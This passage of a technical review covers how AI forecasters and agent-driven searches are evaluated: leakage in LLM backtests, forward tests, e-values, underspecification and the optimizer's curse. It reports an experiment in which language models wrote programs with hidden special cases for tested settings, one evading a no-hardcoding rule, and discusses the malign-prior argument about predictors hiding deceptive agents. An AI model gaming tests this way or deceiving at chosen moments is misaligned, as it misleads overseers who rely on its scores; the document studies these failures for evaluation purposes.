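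Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, measured how well such instructions work for forecasting. They gave nine models 477 questions from Metaculus and told them to use only what anyone could have known before January 2023. Some questions had resolved before every model's training cutoff and the others after it. If the models had obeyed, they should have done about equally well on both groups, as human forecasters did (Brier scores of 0.23 and 0.24). The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the models' scores on the two groups. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics, where the events had received far more coverage.

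Reading a model's reasoning was no substitute for measuring its score. Models trained to reason at length had a larger average gap than the other models, even though 98.8% of their written reasoning did not mention later events. Part of the gap may come from background knowledge of the period rather than knowledge of the outcomes, but the instruction ruled out using either.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tests prompts that tell a model to answer as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date, and counts a success when the model changes its answer to fit that date. Three models succeeded about 82.5% of the time on direct questions of fact, but only 19.2% of the time when the later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told to answer as if its knowledge ended in 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics would take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed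 them had not yet happened. Two reasoning models did much better on these indirect questions, succeeding between 48% and 72% of the time. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports further gains on such questions from prompts that have the model recall relevant knowledge first. But a model can work out which answer fits the earlier date and still give a probability influenced by later events, which is the failure that Li and colleagues measured.

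Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show how little knowledge is enough. Let $P_0$ be the model's honest forecast, $Y$ the outcome (1 or 0), and $w$ the weight that the model gives to a memory of the outcome. The forecast becomes

$$P = (1-w)P_0 + wY.$$

Its distance from the outcome shrinks from $|P_0-Y|$ to $(1-w)|P_0-Y|$, so the squared error drops by

$$(P_0-Y)^2\,\big[1-(1-w)^2\big] = (P_0-Y)^2\,w(2-w).$$

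With $w$ = 0.5, the model gets 75% of the benefit of complete knowledge. If it would have given 30% without the leak to an event that happened, a half-weight memory raises the forecast to 65% and cuts the squared error from 0.49 to 0.12. The benefit is largest for surprising outcomes, where a forecast made without the leak would have had the largest error.

To test this, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a language model on text that included invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions. The text was the same for both copies, except that only the first copy's reports stated the outcomes. One report per question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01 over the second copy's, and 64 reports improved it by 0.063. With 64 reports, the gain was 13 times as large for the hardest fifth of the questions as for the easiest fifth. The formula overstated the gain for the hardest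 fifth because the model used less of the information it was trained on.

A common check for leakage compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. But scores can also get worse after the cutoff because the model's legitimate knowledge of the period just before it goes out of date. Zhang and Stadie ran the check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, and four of the five appeared to have leaks. They prove that the scores alone can't separate leakage from skill and recent knowledge, however many questions the backtest contains. If a model has a Brier score of 0.15 before its cutoff, its score without leakage could be anything from 0.15 to 1.

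Measuring the leak therefore requires a comparison. A sudden change in the score at the cutoff suggests a leak, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually around that date, while memorized outcomes stop there. Another method subtracts the change in a similar model that had no access to the outcomes. Using such comparisons, Zhang and Stadie found a jump of 0.078 in the Brier score of GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. The true inflation per question may be smaller, since in their experiment with planted reports the jump was about twice the actual inflation. They found no significant leakage in several other models, but their tests could have missed leaks of less than about 0.05.

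*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) distinguishes whether a model has memorized an outcome from whether that memory affects its forecast. Its measure of memorization drops sharply for events after the training cutoff.

A model's stated cutoff is only approximate. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. When they told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, although this may have been a guess based on earlier reports that a meeting was likely. The release date is a safer limit, because later events can't have influenced a model whose weights and instructions stay fixed.

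### Time-ordered and purged splits

A random split of historical data puts some training events later than the test events. Developers can avoid this with a time-ordered split, training the model on events up to a certain date and testing it on later ones.

A purged split also removes training events whose outcomes overlap with the test period. Suppose each event is a 30-day return and testing begins on 1 January. A training event that starts on 20 December covers many of the same days as the first test event, so the developer drops all training events that start in the 30 days before the test. The developer can also leave a further gap, called an embargo, in case some effects outlast the overlap.

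These splits control only the data the developer uses for fitting. They can't remove what a language model learned in its original training, recover the original figures after a company has revised them, or correct a biased choice of questions. They also don't limit the search, which can score thousands of candidates on the same later period.

The order of events in the training data also causes problems when developers train a model to forecast. If the model learns from a year of events in sequence, it has already learned what happened from January to November when it forecasts December. Paleka and colleagues point out that this teaches it to predict a short way ahead, even if the developer wanted forecasts for a whole year. If the developer shuffles the events instead, a question about who won an election could reveal who won the primaries.

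### Sealed holdouts and forward tests

A sealed holdout is a set of past events that nobody uses until the search has ended and the developer has frozen the winner. The developer then scores the winner on it once. With 1,000 independent events, that score has a standard error of about 1.45 points and no inflation from the search, however many candidates the search tried.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) sets out rules for using such data when an agent proposes changes to itself. The developer fixes the measure of success and the smallest worthwhile improvement before seeing any results, and logs every use of the data. If anyone modifies a proposed change because of its result, the modified version has to be tested on a new sample.

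A sealed holdout removes the score inflation due to luck and feedback, but its events are still in the past. A language model's training data may include their outcomes, and conditions may have changed since. In a forward test, the developer freezes the predictor before the events happen, so their outcomes can't leak into it, and the test also measures accuracy under current conditions.

The main drawback is how long it takes. Suppose a developer wants to show that a predictor is more than 70% accurate, using a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false success, and wants an 80% chance of passing if the true accuracy is 72%. The 2-point difference has to cover 1.645 standard errors for the first requirement and 0.842 for the second, so

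$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.70\times0.30}+0.842\sqrt{0.72\times0.28}}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 3{,}200.$$

The forecast events must be independent. With a correlation of 0.1 among the 50 hospitals, the test would need 5.9 times as many forecasts, about 18,900, which would take more than seven years.

Comparing two predictors on the same events can take fewer events when the predictors are similar, because only the events on which they disagree help show which is more accurate. If one is 2 percentage points more accurate and they disagree on 10% of events, about 1,500 events are enough. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 41% of events, and the test would take about 6,400.

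For a trading strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of $S$ and a standard error of $1/\sqrt y$ after $y$ years, the same two requirements give

$$y = \left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{S}\right)^2,$$

or about 25 years for a ratio of 0.5 and 6 years for a ratio of 1. Gençay notes that breadth can substitute for time. If the strategy has a ratio of 0.5 in each of four independent markets, trading all four together has a ratio of 1, and the test takes 6 years.

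Large failures show up much sooner. If leakage made a predictor look 72% accurate when its true accuracy is 60%, about 140 new events give an 80% chance of showing that the true accuracy is below 70%. A short forward test is therefore a good way to detect serious leakage, even if it is far too short to confirm a small improvement.

### Checking a forward test while it runs

Few developers would wait years without looking at the results, but checking an ordinary test repeatedly raises the chance of a false success. Someone who checks a two-sided 5% test at ten equally spaced points, and stops at the first significant result, will report a false success about 19% of the time.

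E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the predictor is no better than the standard it has to beat. One way to construct it is as the money in an imaginary bet. The developer starts with \$1 and bets that the predictor is more than 70% accurate. After each event, the developer multiplies the money by 0.72/0.70 if the predictor was right and by 0.28/0.30 if it was wrong. If the true accuracy is exactly 70%, the expected multiplier is

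$$0.70\times\frac{0.72}{0.70}+0.30\times\frac{0.28}{0.30} = 1,$$

and at any lower accuracy it is below 1. The money therefore doesn't grow on average, whenever the developer decides to stop. Now suppose the developer stops on reaching \$20. Since the expected amount at that point is at most \$1,

$$20\times\Pr(\text{the money ever reaches }\$20)\;\le\;1,$$

so the chance of a false success is at most 5%, even if the developer checks after every event.

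If the true accuracy is 72%, the logarithm of the money rises on average by

$$0.72\ln\frac{0.72}{0.70}+0.28\ln\frac{0.28}{0.30}\approx 0.00097$$

per event. Reaching \$20 requires a rise of $\ln 20$, or 3.0, which takes about 3,100 events on average. About half of all such tests would finish within 2,400 events, but an 80% chance of success takes about 4,500, compared with 3,200 for the test of fixed length.

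The events don't have to be independent, as long as a predictor no better than the standard would have at most a 70% chance of being right on the next event, whatever has happened so far. Forecasts that resolve together, such as those for 50 hospitals in one week, have to count as a single bet. Gençay notes that people in finance have used e-values mainly to check risk forecasts for regulators, and knows of no earlier work that used them to correct for the size of an AI search.

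### When forward tests become a reused test

New events protect a developer only if the number of attempts is small or the test accounts for it. Suppose a developer runs 20 forward tests one after another, each with a new predictor and new events, and accepts the first predictor that passes at the 5% level. If every predictor is exactly 70% accurate, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The developer can prevent this by dividing the 5% among the tests in advance, for example allowing 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. With e-values, a developer who tests 100 predictors at once can require \$2,000 instead of \$20, which takes about 2.5 times as many events.

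Public forward tests face the same problem. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly scores AI systems on new questions. Half of the questions in each round come from prediction markets and similar sites, and the forecasters see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether each of 527 entries beat the market. After a correction for the 527 tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

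Two entries passed an uncorrected test: a system from the company Cassi AI (p = 0.004) and the median forecast (p = 0.017) of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Dominus calculates that luck alone would produce about two such successes among the 90 entries that weren't clearly worse than the market. But other people had already singled out these two, so Dominus argues that it is fair to judge them without the correction.

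### How AI forecasters score on live questions

Live tests from around the same time contradicted several 2024 papers that used backtests to argue that language models could match or beat expert forecasters. In contests run by Metaculus, a team of the best AI forecasters, known as bots, competed with a team of professional forecasters on questions whose outcomes weren't yet known. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

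| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 0.036 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 0.079 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 0.001 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | not significant |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.935 |

Because of such results and the risk of leakage, *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review from Metaculus, doesn't accept the backtests as proof that bots had matched superforecasters.

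By summer 2026, the teams were almost level. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, in August.

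ForecastBench is a similar case. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the different sets of questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from a company that sells superforecasts, objects that the AI systems kept improving while the human baseline stayed the same.

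The market prices also make these scores hard to interpret. On an index where higher is better and a constant answer of 50% scores 50, Dominus found that ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi AI. Many entries therefore get most of their accuracy from the market price, although the best ones appear to improve on it.

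By November 2026, AI forecasters equalled or beat the best people on standard questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). It is still unknown how well this success carries over to other kinds of question, such as conditional forecasts. An example is how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won the next election. An agent that compares possible actions needs conditional forecasts about events that its own choices may cause.

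## Predictors that fit the past and fail afterwards

An agent that does something new may create conditions that no past event covers. Two predictors can make the same predictions for every past event and different ones for those new conditions. This difference isn't due to luck, so adding more events of the same kind would not show which predictor to trust.

### Equal records, different forecasts

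Suppose hospital admissions rise in exactly the weeks when flu cases rise, and school absences have always risen and fallen with flu cases. One predictor predicts higher admissions when flu cases rise, and another does so when absences rise. Both are right about every past week, whether the backtest covers 50 weeks or a million. During a school holiday, flu cases can rise while nobody is absent, and then only the predictor that uses flu cases is right.

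In symbols, two candidates can have

$$R_{\text{past}}(h_1) = R_{\text{past}}(h_2) \quad\text{but}\quad R_{\text{new}}(h_1) \ne R_{\text{new}}(h_2).$$

More past data brings each measured score closer to $R_{\text{past}}$, which is the same for both.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a method for producing predictors underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. Some of these predictors do work in new conditions, but their scores don't show which ones. The authors distinguish this from cases where the old data favor a bad predictor. For example, one skin cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks were informative in the old images, so the most accurate predictor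 had to use them, and any predictor that used them would do worse on unmarked skin.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Let $\beta$ be the daily transmission rate and $D$ the average number of days a patient stays infectious. If $I$ people are infected and $S$ of the $N$ people in the population can still catch the disease, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \Big(\beta\,\frac{S}{N} - \frac{1}{D}\Big) I.$$

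Early on, $S/N$ is close to 1, so infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts reveal this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, these two models fit the same early data:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate $\beta$, per day | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Days infectious, $D$ | 10 | 2 |
| Early growth rate, per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Largest share of people infected at once | 30% | 4.5% |
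| Growth rate if a policy halves $\beta$ | +0.05 | −0.15 |

In both models, cases at first double about every 3.5 days. Their peaks differ because the largest share infected at once, $1-(1+\ln \beta D)/\beta D$, depends on the product of $\beta$ and $D$. The choice of model also affects what an agent should do, because halving transmission leaves the epidemic growing in model A but makes it shrink in model B. In a simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, the result depended on the value of $D$ at which the fitting program happened to start.

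Real predictors show the same pattern. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 versions of a genetic score that predicts the pressure inside a person's eye. People tend to inherit genetic variants in clusters, so the versions could use different variants from the same cluster and do about equally well on British test data. Their accuracy varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135, so knowing which version did best on the British data would help very little in choosing one for people from other backgrounds.

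D'Amour and colleagues also trained many copies of the same neural networks, changing details as small as the random seed. The copies scored nearly the same on ordinary test data but differently on stress tests, which are designed to expose a particular weakness. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from patient records. In a theoretical model, they found that a small shift in the inputs could triple one network's error while hardly affecting another with the same score.

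### What offline checks cannot identify

The same problem limits any check that relies on stored data. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) describes an agent that proposes new access rules for a computer system. The rules pass every test on stored requests. In one possible world they remain safe, while in another the mix of users changes and the rules later harm a small group. If both worlds have the same records before deployment, checking those records can't tell the worlds apart.

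Suppose a check approves the rules with probability $p$, rejects them with probability $q$ and abstains with probability $r$. It receives the same records in both worlds, so these probabilities are the same too. Approval is an error in the harmful world, and rejection is an error in the safe one. Since $p+q=1-r$,

$$\max(p,q) \;\ge\; \frac{1-r}{2}.$$

A check that abstains 20% of the time is therefore wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the two worlds.

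Behera and Payal note that this reasoning is standard. They turned it into a benchmark with 272 pairs of simulated worlds, covering access rules, schedules and shared servers. The two worlds in each pair had identical records through 50 rounds of updates but opposite outcomes after deployment. Each of the nine kinds of check, including a reused holdout and a test based on e-values, made the same decisions in both worlds of every pair.

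That result follows from the design. It confirms that the benchmark doesn't leak the answers, but it doesn't show how often such pairs occur in practice. The bound also applies only to the worse of the two worlds. A developer with good reason to think the harmful world is unlikely can still decide sensibly, but that reason has to come from outside the records.

New outcomes can separate the two worlds. Behera and Payal's monitor counts harm separately for each group of users after the change. For a group with $n$ outcomes so far, it places limits on either side of the observed harm rate at a distance of

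$$r_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2G\,n(n+1)/\alpha\big)}{2n}},$$

where $G$ is the number of groups and $\alpha$ is the total chance of error. The monitor approves the change once every group's upper limit is at or below the acceptable rate, and rejects it if any group's lower limit is above that rate. Otherwise it remains undecided. With 20,000 observations per run, it made the right decision in at least 16 of 20 runs for every world in the benchmark.

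In a harder test with smaller differences in harm, rarer groups and missing outcomes, the monitor reliably separated safe from harmful worlds in only four of 18 settings. Rare groups are especially slow to check. With two groups and $\alpha$ = 5%, the monitor needs about 900 outcomes from a group with a true harm rate of 5% before its upper limit on that rate falls to 15%. If that group makes up 2% of users, the monitor needs about 45,000 observations. The monitor also assumes that harm rates stay constant and that outcomes don't go missing because of the harm itself.

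### Programs that treat the test as a special case

A search can favor candidates that fail outside the test, because it rewards only what the test measures. In Gallego's experiment with graphics programs, for example, 16 of 53 winners lost their advantage in a new setting. Gallego timed each program repeatedly and the gains in the tested settings were real, so luck in the measurements does not explain these failures.

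Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 revised programs for 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography. A program counted as a win if it ran at least 5% faster than the original in the tested settings. After each search, Gallego ran the winner once in a hidden setting, such as a new problem size or a different kind of input. The table shows the causes of the 16 failures, with speeds as multiples of the original program's.

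| Cause | Failures | Example | Tested settings | Hidden setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code tuned for the tested settings and slow elsewhere | 9 | GPT-5.5, Fourier transform | 2.95 | 0.23 |
| Wrong answers outside the tested settings | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cryptographic proof | 36.5 | Wrong answer |
| A method suited only to the tested data or sizes | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorting numbers into buckets | 6.87 | 1.02 |
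| No room for improvement (benign) | 2 | Claude Opus 4.7, wave simulation | 1.26 | 1.00 |

Most of the tuned programs contained an explicit check for the tested settings, but one did not. In that program, Claude Opus 4.7 had sped up a routine that each processor thread used three times in the tested mode and fifteen times in the hidden one. The additional copies of the routine needed more fast memory than the processor had, so the program ran at about a third of its original speed in the hidden mode. That mode never appeared in the model's written reasoning over ten rounds.

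The bucket program worked well when the numbers were evenly spread, as in the tests, but gained almost nothing when a few values were very common. In the wave simulation, the original program already used 97% of the hardware's capacity at the hidden size. Including such benign cases makes the failure rate look worse than it is.

Three of the 12 cryptography tasks accidentally described the hidden setting, which made the results look better. Four winners contained special code for that setting, and all four passed the final check. Gallego repeated the searches on these tasks with and without the description, and the special code it had prompted disappeared when it was removed. The overall pass rate hardly changed, but on one task, GPT-5.5's winner ran in the hidden setting at 2.31 times the original speed when the search included the description and at 0.68 times when it didn't.

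Hiding a setting doesn't help if it is predictable. One winner had special code for a standard length used in cryptography, although nobody had given the model that length. Gallego caught two other programs by testing them on problem sizes that were not powers of two, because the models had tailored them only to powers of two.

Instructions didn't prevent special cases either. One task prohibited the models from building the tested values into their programs. The winning program followed this rule by reading the value as it ran, but it switched to special code when the value was the one used in the tests.

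A program that forecasts hospital admissions could likewise use hospital names to apply detailed rules to the hospitals in the backtest and a crude average to all others. The crude average would never affect the program's score, so the search would not select for a better one.

The 30% failure rate is a rough estimate, because Gallego ran one search per model and task, all on the same type of chip. When he repeated three of the searches, one again produced a winner that failed, but because of a different special case, one again gave a benign result, and one didn't reproduce the original gain.

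### Predictors that contain goal-directed agents

All of these failures can occur in predictors without goals. In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published a more speculative argument about predictors that would choose when to be wrong. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains it in detail.

The argument starts from an idealized search over all possible computer programs. Each program begins with a weight proportional to $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is its length in bits. The search discards programs that contradict the data and lets the rest vote on what comes next, according to their weights. These starting weights define the Solomonoff prior, which favors short programs but ignores how long they take to run. The argument has five steps:

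1. A short program can simulate a whole world. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules, takes between 6 and 96 bytes to write, depending on the programming language. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes could describe a world in which intelligent life develops.
2. With unlimited running time, some of these worlds produce beings with goals, who can work out what kind of program they live in.
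3. Some of them want to influence other worlds, including ours. They could do so if people here used the idealized search to make an important decision.
4. They work out what data the search has received and make their own world's output match it, so that their program keeps its weight. When a decision they care about arrives, they change the forecast.
5. Their program can outweigh the honest ones. An honest program that simulates our world also has to specify where in it the data come from. The beings can work this out by looking for important decisions, so their program doesn't have to include it.

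If two programs have both predicted all the data so far, the ratio of their weights hasn't changed from the start:

$$\frac{w_{\text{agents}}}{w_{\text{honest}}} = 2^{\,L_{\text{honest}}-L_{\text{agents}}}.$$

A program that is 20 bits shorter has about a million times the weight, however much data they have both predicted.

The idealized search is guaranteed a total loss, in bits, no greater than the best honest program's loss plus that program's length. But the guarantee doesn't limit when errors happen, as a commenter on Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) points out. If the honest program is 10,000 bits long, and each serious error means assigning a probability of 1/1,000 to what actually happens, the guarantee allows about 1,000 such errors. A program would lose most of its weight after its first serious error, but that one wrong forecast might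 be enough to cause harm.

According to *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* (2021), a predictor that was right about every event it ever predicted could not manipulate anyone. But a predictor can be right on all the training and test data and fail only in use, so a perfect record on that data does not show that it is safe.

Each part of this argument has met objections. The idealized search would need unlimited computing power. nostalgebraist (2024) argues in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* that the simulated beings couldn't compute the search's forecasts either, so they would struggle to know how to influence those forecasts. The beings could study practical versions of the search, but those would favor fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole world is extremely slow.

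For today's searches, this is a strong objection to the literal story. Scoring a candidate took about five seconds in one of the Bitcoin searches by Kvasiuk and colleagues, far too little time to simulate the rise of a civilization. The objection is less convincing against the general idea. In a reply to nostalgebraist, a commenter argues that real prediction methods are not perfectly efficient, so a search may find a program that contains a better reasoner than the search itself. A candidate could also use a capable reasoner without simulating its evolution, for example by calling a language model.

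*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) describes a version of the problem that doesn't require an idealized search. In it, an AI system honestly tries to predict what people will observe, but its forecasts can be manipulated because it takes seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation.

Another objection is that honest predictors should be simpler, since they don't need an instruction to turn dishonest at some point. Xu replies that the dishonest programs wouldn't need one either, because the beings inside them would choose when to deceive, using the same reasoning that lets them predict well. Which kind of program is simpler then depends on whether it takes more bits to describe the beings' world or to specify where our data come from, and Wyeth finds no clear answer.

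The beings would also have no way to tell, from inside a simulated world, which part of it the program outputs as a forecast. Xu suggests they could try many likely places at once. Groups with different goals might also cancel out one another's influence, although Xu thinks one simple world could dominate.

Honest predictors have a clearer advantage in ordinary forecasting. A few equations fitted to past admissions can forecast next week's fairly well, and adding an agent with goals would make the program longer without making it more accurate. Wyeth, who once rejected Christiano's argument, no longer sees an obvious logical flaw in it but guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

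Many predictors are neural networks, and there is a separate reason to doubt that training would give them such goals. Developers train a network by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to its internal numbers to reduce its error. If the training events have already happened, considering how a forecast might change the world can't reduce that error, so training wouldn't strengthen a tendency to do so. Training would strengthen a tendency to plan in a robot that learns to run a factory, because even a little planning improves its results.

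The counterargument is that planning may be a by-product of abilities that do improve forecasts, such as searching for the best explanation of the data. If a network acquired goals this way, it might predict accurately during training because that served its goals, and training would then preserve it. Both arguments are informal. The case for safety is also weaker if a network keeps learning from live events that its forecasts influence, because it could then reduce its error by making the world more predictable.

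A search that writes programs and keeps whichever score best would keep a program that raised its score by corrupting the scoring software, and would then look for improved versions of it. Gradient descent generally wouldn't refine such a trick if a network happened on one, because it calculates its changes from the intended formula for the error.

### Remedies beyond the trial count

Correcting for the number of trials removes luck from a score, but in all these cases the score may be accurate. The two epidemic models have the same record, so any correction based on that record gives the same result for both. Gallego's programs really were faster in the tested settings. A predictor that contained an agent would have scored well because it predicted well. Requiring a higher score could even favor programs tuned to the tested settings, because such tuning is an easy way to achieve a large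 gain.

Testing under varied conditions is more useful. D'Amour and colleagues describe stress tests that score separate groups, use data from a different source, or alter one input to see whether the output changes as it should. For the hospital model, a developer could hold out whole hospitals and winters, or include periods when a policy changed. Gallego recommends testing under conditions that a model can't list in advance, such as unusual distributions of data, and measuring performance as well as correctness. Eight of the nine programs with tuned code gave correct answers in the hidden setting but ran slower than the original.

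The number of conditions needed depends on how often a predictor fails. If it fails in a share $p$ of them, the chance that $m$ randomly chosen conditions all miss the problem is

$$(1-p)^m.$$

A predictor that fails in 10% of conditions has less than a 5% chance of passing tests in 29 randomly chosen conditions. If it fails in only 0.1% of conditions, about 3,000 tests are needed to reduce the chance to that level. Varied tests are therefore good at finding common failures but are likely to miss a predictor that would fail only at one important moment. The test conditions also have to stay hidden from the search, since a search that receives the results can select predictors that pass those particular tests.

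Preferring simple candidates would remove many with long lists of exceptions, just as preferring short descriptions limits overfitting. But one special case takes only a few bits to describe, and the two epidemic models are equally simple. Christiano already assumes a strong preference for short programs in his argument. Limiting running time would help against simulated worlds, though Xu notes that a fast program might still contain an agent.

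Outside knowledge can be used to choose between models when simplicity isn't enough to decide. In the epidemic example, doctors could observe how long patients stay infectious. If they stay infectious for about two days, model A is wrong, even though it fits every early case count.

A developer can also inspect how a candidate works. Gallego found that a simple text search for code that checks the tested values would have caught every program with an explicit special case. It would have missed the routine that overloaded the processor's memory and a program that gave wrong answers because one constant was off by 5 units in $2^{33}$. Inspection is harder still for neural networks, which have no readable list of rules. If several candidates with good records remain and their predictions differ, the agent can at least tell that the past data do not settle the question.

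## How an inflated score changes what an agent does

An inflated score does no harm if it leaves the agent's choice unchanged. Suppose an agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, and every estimate is too high by the same amount $c$. The same action still comes out on top:

$$\arg\max_a\,(v_a + c) = \arg\max_a v_a.$$

A hospital choosing among three staffing plans that each look \$50,000 better than they are will still pick the best one, but the result will be \$50,000 worse than expected. This kind of error can change the decision when an agent also has an option whose value it already knows, such as doing nothing. Overstating all the other options by the same amount makes acting look better relative to doing nothing than it is.

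### When more searching leads to a worse decision

In the running example, every predictor is right about 70% of new events. Let acting on a forecast pay 1 if the forecast is right and cost 3 if it is wrong, while not acting pays nothing. With accuracy $p$, the expected payoff from acting is

$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 75%. The agent should therefore never act on any of these predictors, because each action would lose 0.2 on average. An agent that believes the winning score behaves as follows.

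| Candidates scored | Average winning score | Expected payoff at that score | Decision | Real average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | −0.20 | Abstain | 0 |
| 1,000 | 74.7% | −0.01 | Abstain | 0 |
| 10,000 | 75.6% | +0.02 | Act | −0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 77.1% | +0.08 | Act | −0.20 |

The average winning score passes 75% at about 2,100 candidates. Some searches are luckier than average, so about one in five searches over 1,000 candidates produces a winner that scores above 75%.

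In the version of the example where skill varies, the winning score is above 75% with either 1,000 or a million candidates, so an agent that trusted that score would act. The winners' true accuracies were 71.8% and 72.8%, so the agent would lose 0.13 per action after the smaller search and 0.09 after the larger one.

An inflated score can also do harm when acting is the right decision, because it can make the agent stake too much. The Kelly criterion, a standard rule for repeated bets, maximizes the long-run growth of the bettor's capital. At these odds, it risks a fraction $4p-3$ of the capital on each bet, where $p$ is the probability of winning. Suppose a predictor is 78% accurate but appears 85% accurate. The agent should risk 12% of its capital, which would grow by about 0.25% per bet. If it trusts the score, it risks 40%, and its capital shrinks by about 1.5% per bet even though every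 bet is favorable.

### The optimizer's curse

The same bias appears when an agent uses a single model to compare several actions. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of action $i$ and $V_i$ an estimate that is right on average. Let $i^*$ be the action with the highest estimate. The argument for the winner of a search over predictors applies to actions too, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof along the same lines:

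$$\mathbb{E}[V_{i^*}] \;\ge\; \max_i \mu_i \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mu_{i^*}].$$

With two equally good actions and independent normal errors, the chosen one looks 0.56 standard deviations better than it is.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the agent may still be making the best decisions its information allows, even though it overestimates how well they will turn out. The post considers an agent that has to choose between two actions in each of several possible situations. Averaging over the situations reduces the random error but not the bias, because the estimate for every situation is too high. With 100 equally likely situations, the average is still 0.56 standard deviations too high, while its random error is only about 0.08.

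Such an agent will also overestimate the value of leaving decisions open, though flexibility is often worth something. It values each open decision at the highest estimate among the options, which adds upward bias. A plan that fixes every step in advance has no bias from this source.

Errors in the same direction reduce this bias, as they do for correlated candidates, but errors in opposite directions increase it. Smith and Winkler give an example of two equally good actions, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount $d$. The chosen estimate is too high by $d/2$ on average if the errors are independent, and always by $d$ if they always go in opposite directions. Opposite errors are common in planning. For example, a forecast of too many hospital admissions makes extra staff look more useful than they are and normal staffing look worse than it is.

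### Choosing a model and then an action

An agent that searches for a world model and then plans with it selects twice, and each selection adds its own bias. Suppose the agent takes the best of a million candidates and adjusts its probabilities so that they average 77.1%, in line with the backtest. For each decision it can choose among ten actions, all of which truly succeed 70% of the time. The model's probabilities for the ten actions also have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best-looking action then appears to have a success rate of

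$$77.1 + 1.54\times 3 = 81.7\%.$$

The agent expects to gain 0.27 but loses 0.20. Of the 11.7 points of error, 7.1 come from the search over models and 4.6 from the choice among actions.

Correcting only for the number of models would leave the second part in place. With the average corrected to 70%, the best of ten actions would look 74.6% likely to succeed and the agent would abstain, but the best of twenty would look 75.6% likely and the agent would act. Planners often compare thousands of plans for a single decision, and a log of the models tried doesn't include those plans.

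### Actions that the backtest doesn't cover

A backtest measures how well a model predicts what followed the actions that people actually took. A planner needs to know what would follow an action that the agent chooses. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, write the two quantities as

$$P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{history}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{history},\, do(\text{action})),$$

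where "do" means that someone sets the action from outside, whatever would normally have led to it. Old records can answer the planner's question only if they include the information that influenced past choices, and if they cover the actions the planner is considering.

Suppose hospital managers called in extra nurses whenever they heard of an outbreak, but nobody recorded the warnings. Extra nurses would then tend to arrive just before admissions rose, and a model could forecast admissions well from staffing figures. A planner using that model might conclude that cutting staff reduces admissions. More weeks of data under the same managers would only strengthen the pattern. The backtest also can't test the model's forecast for closing a ward in winter if the hospital has never done so.

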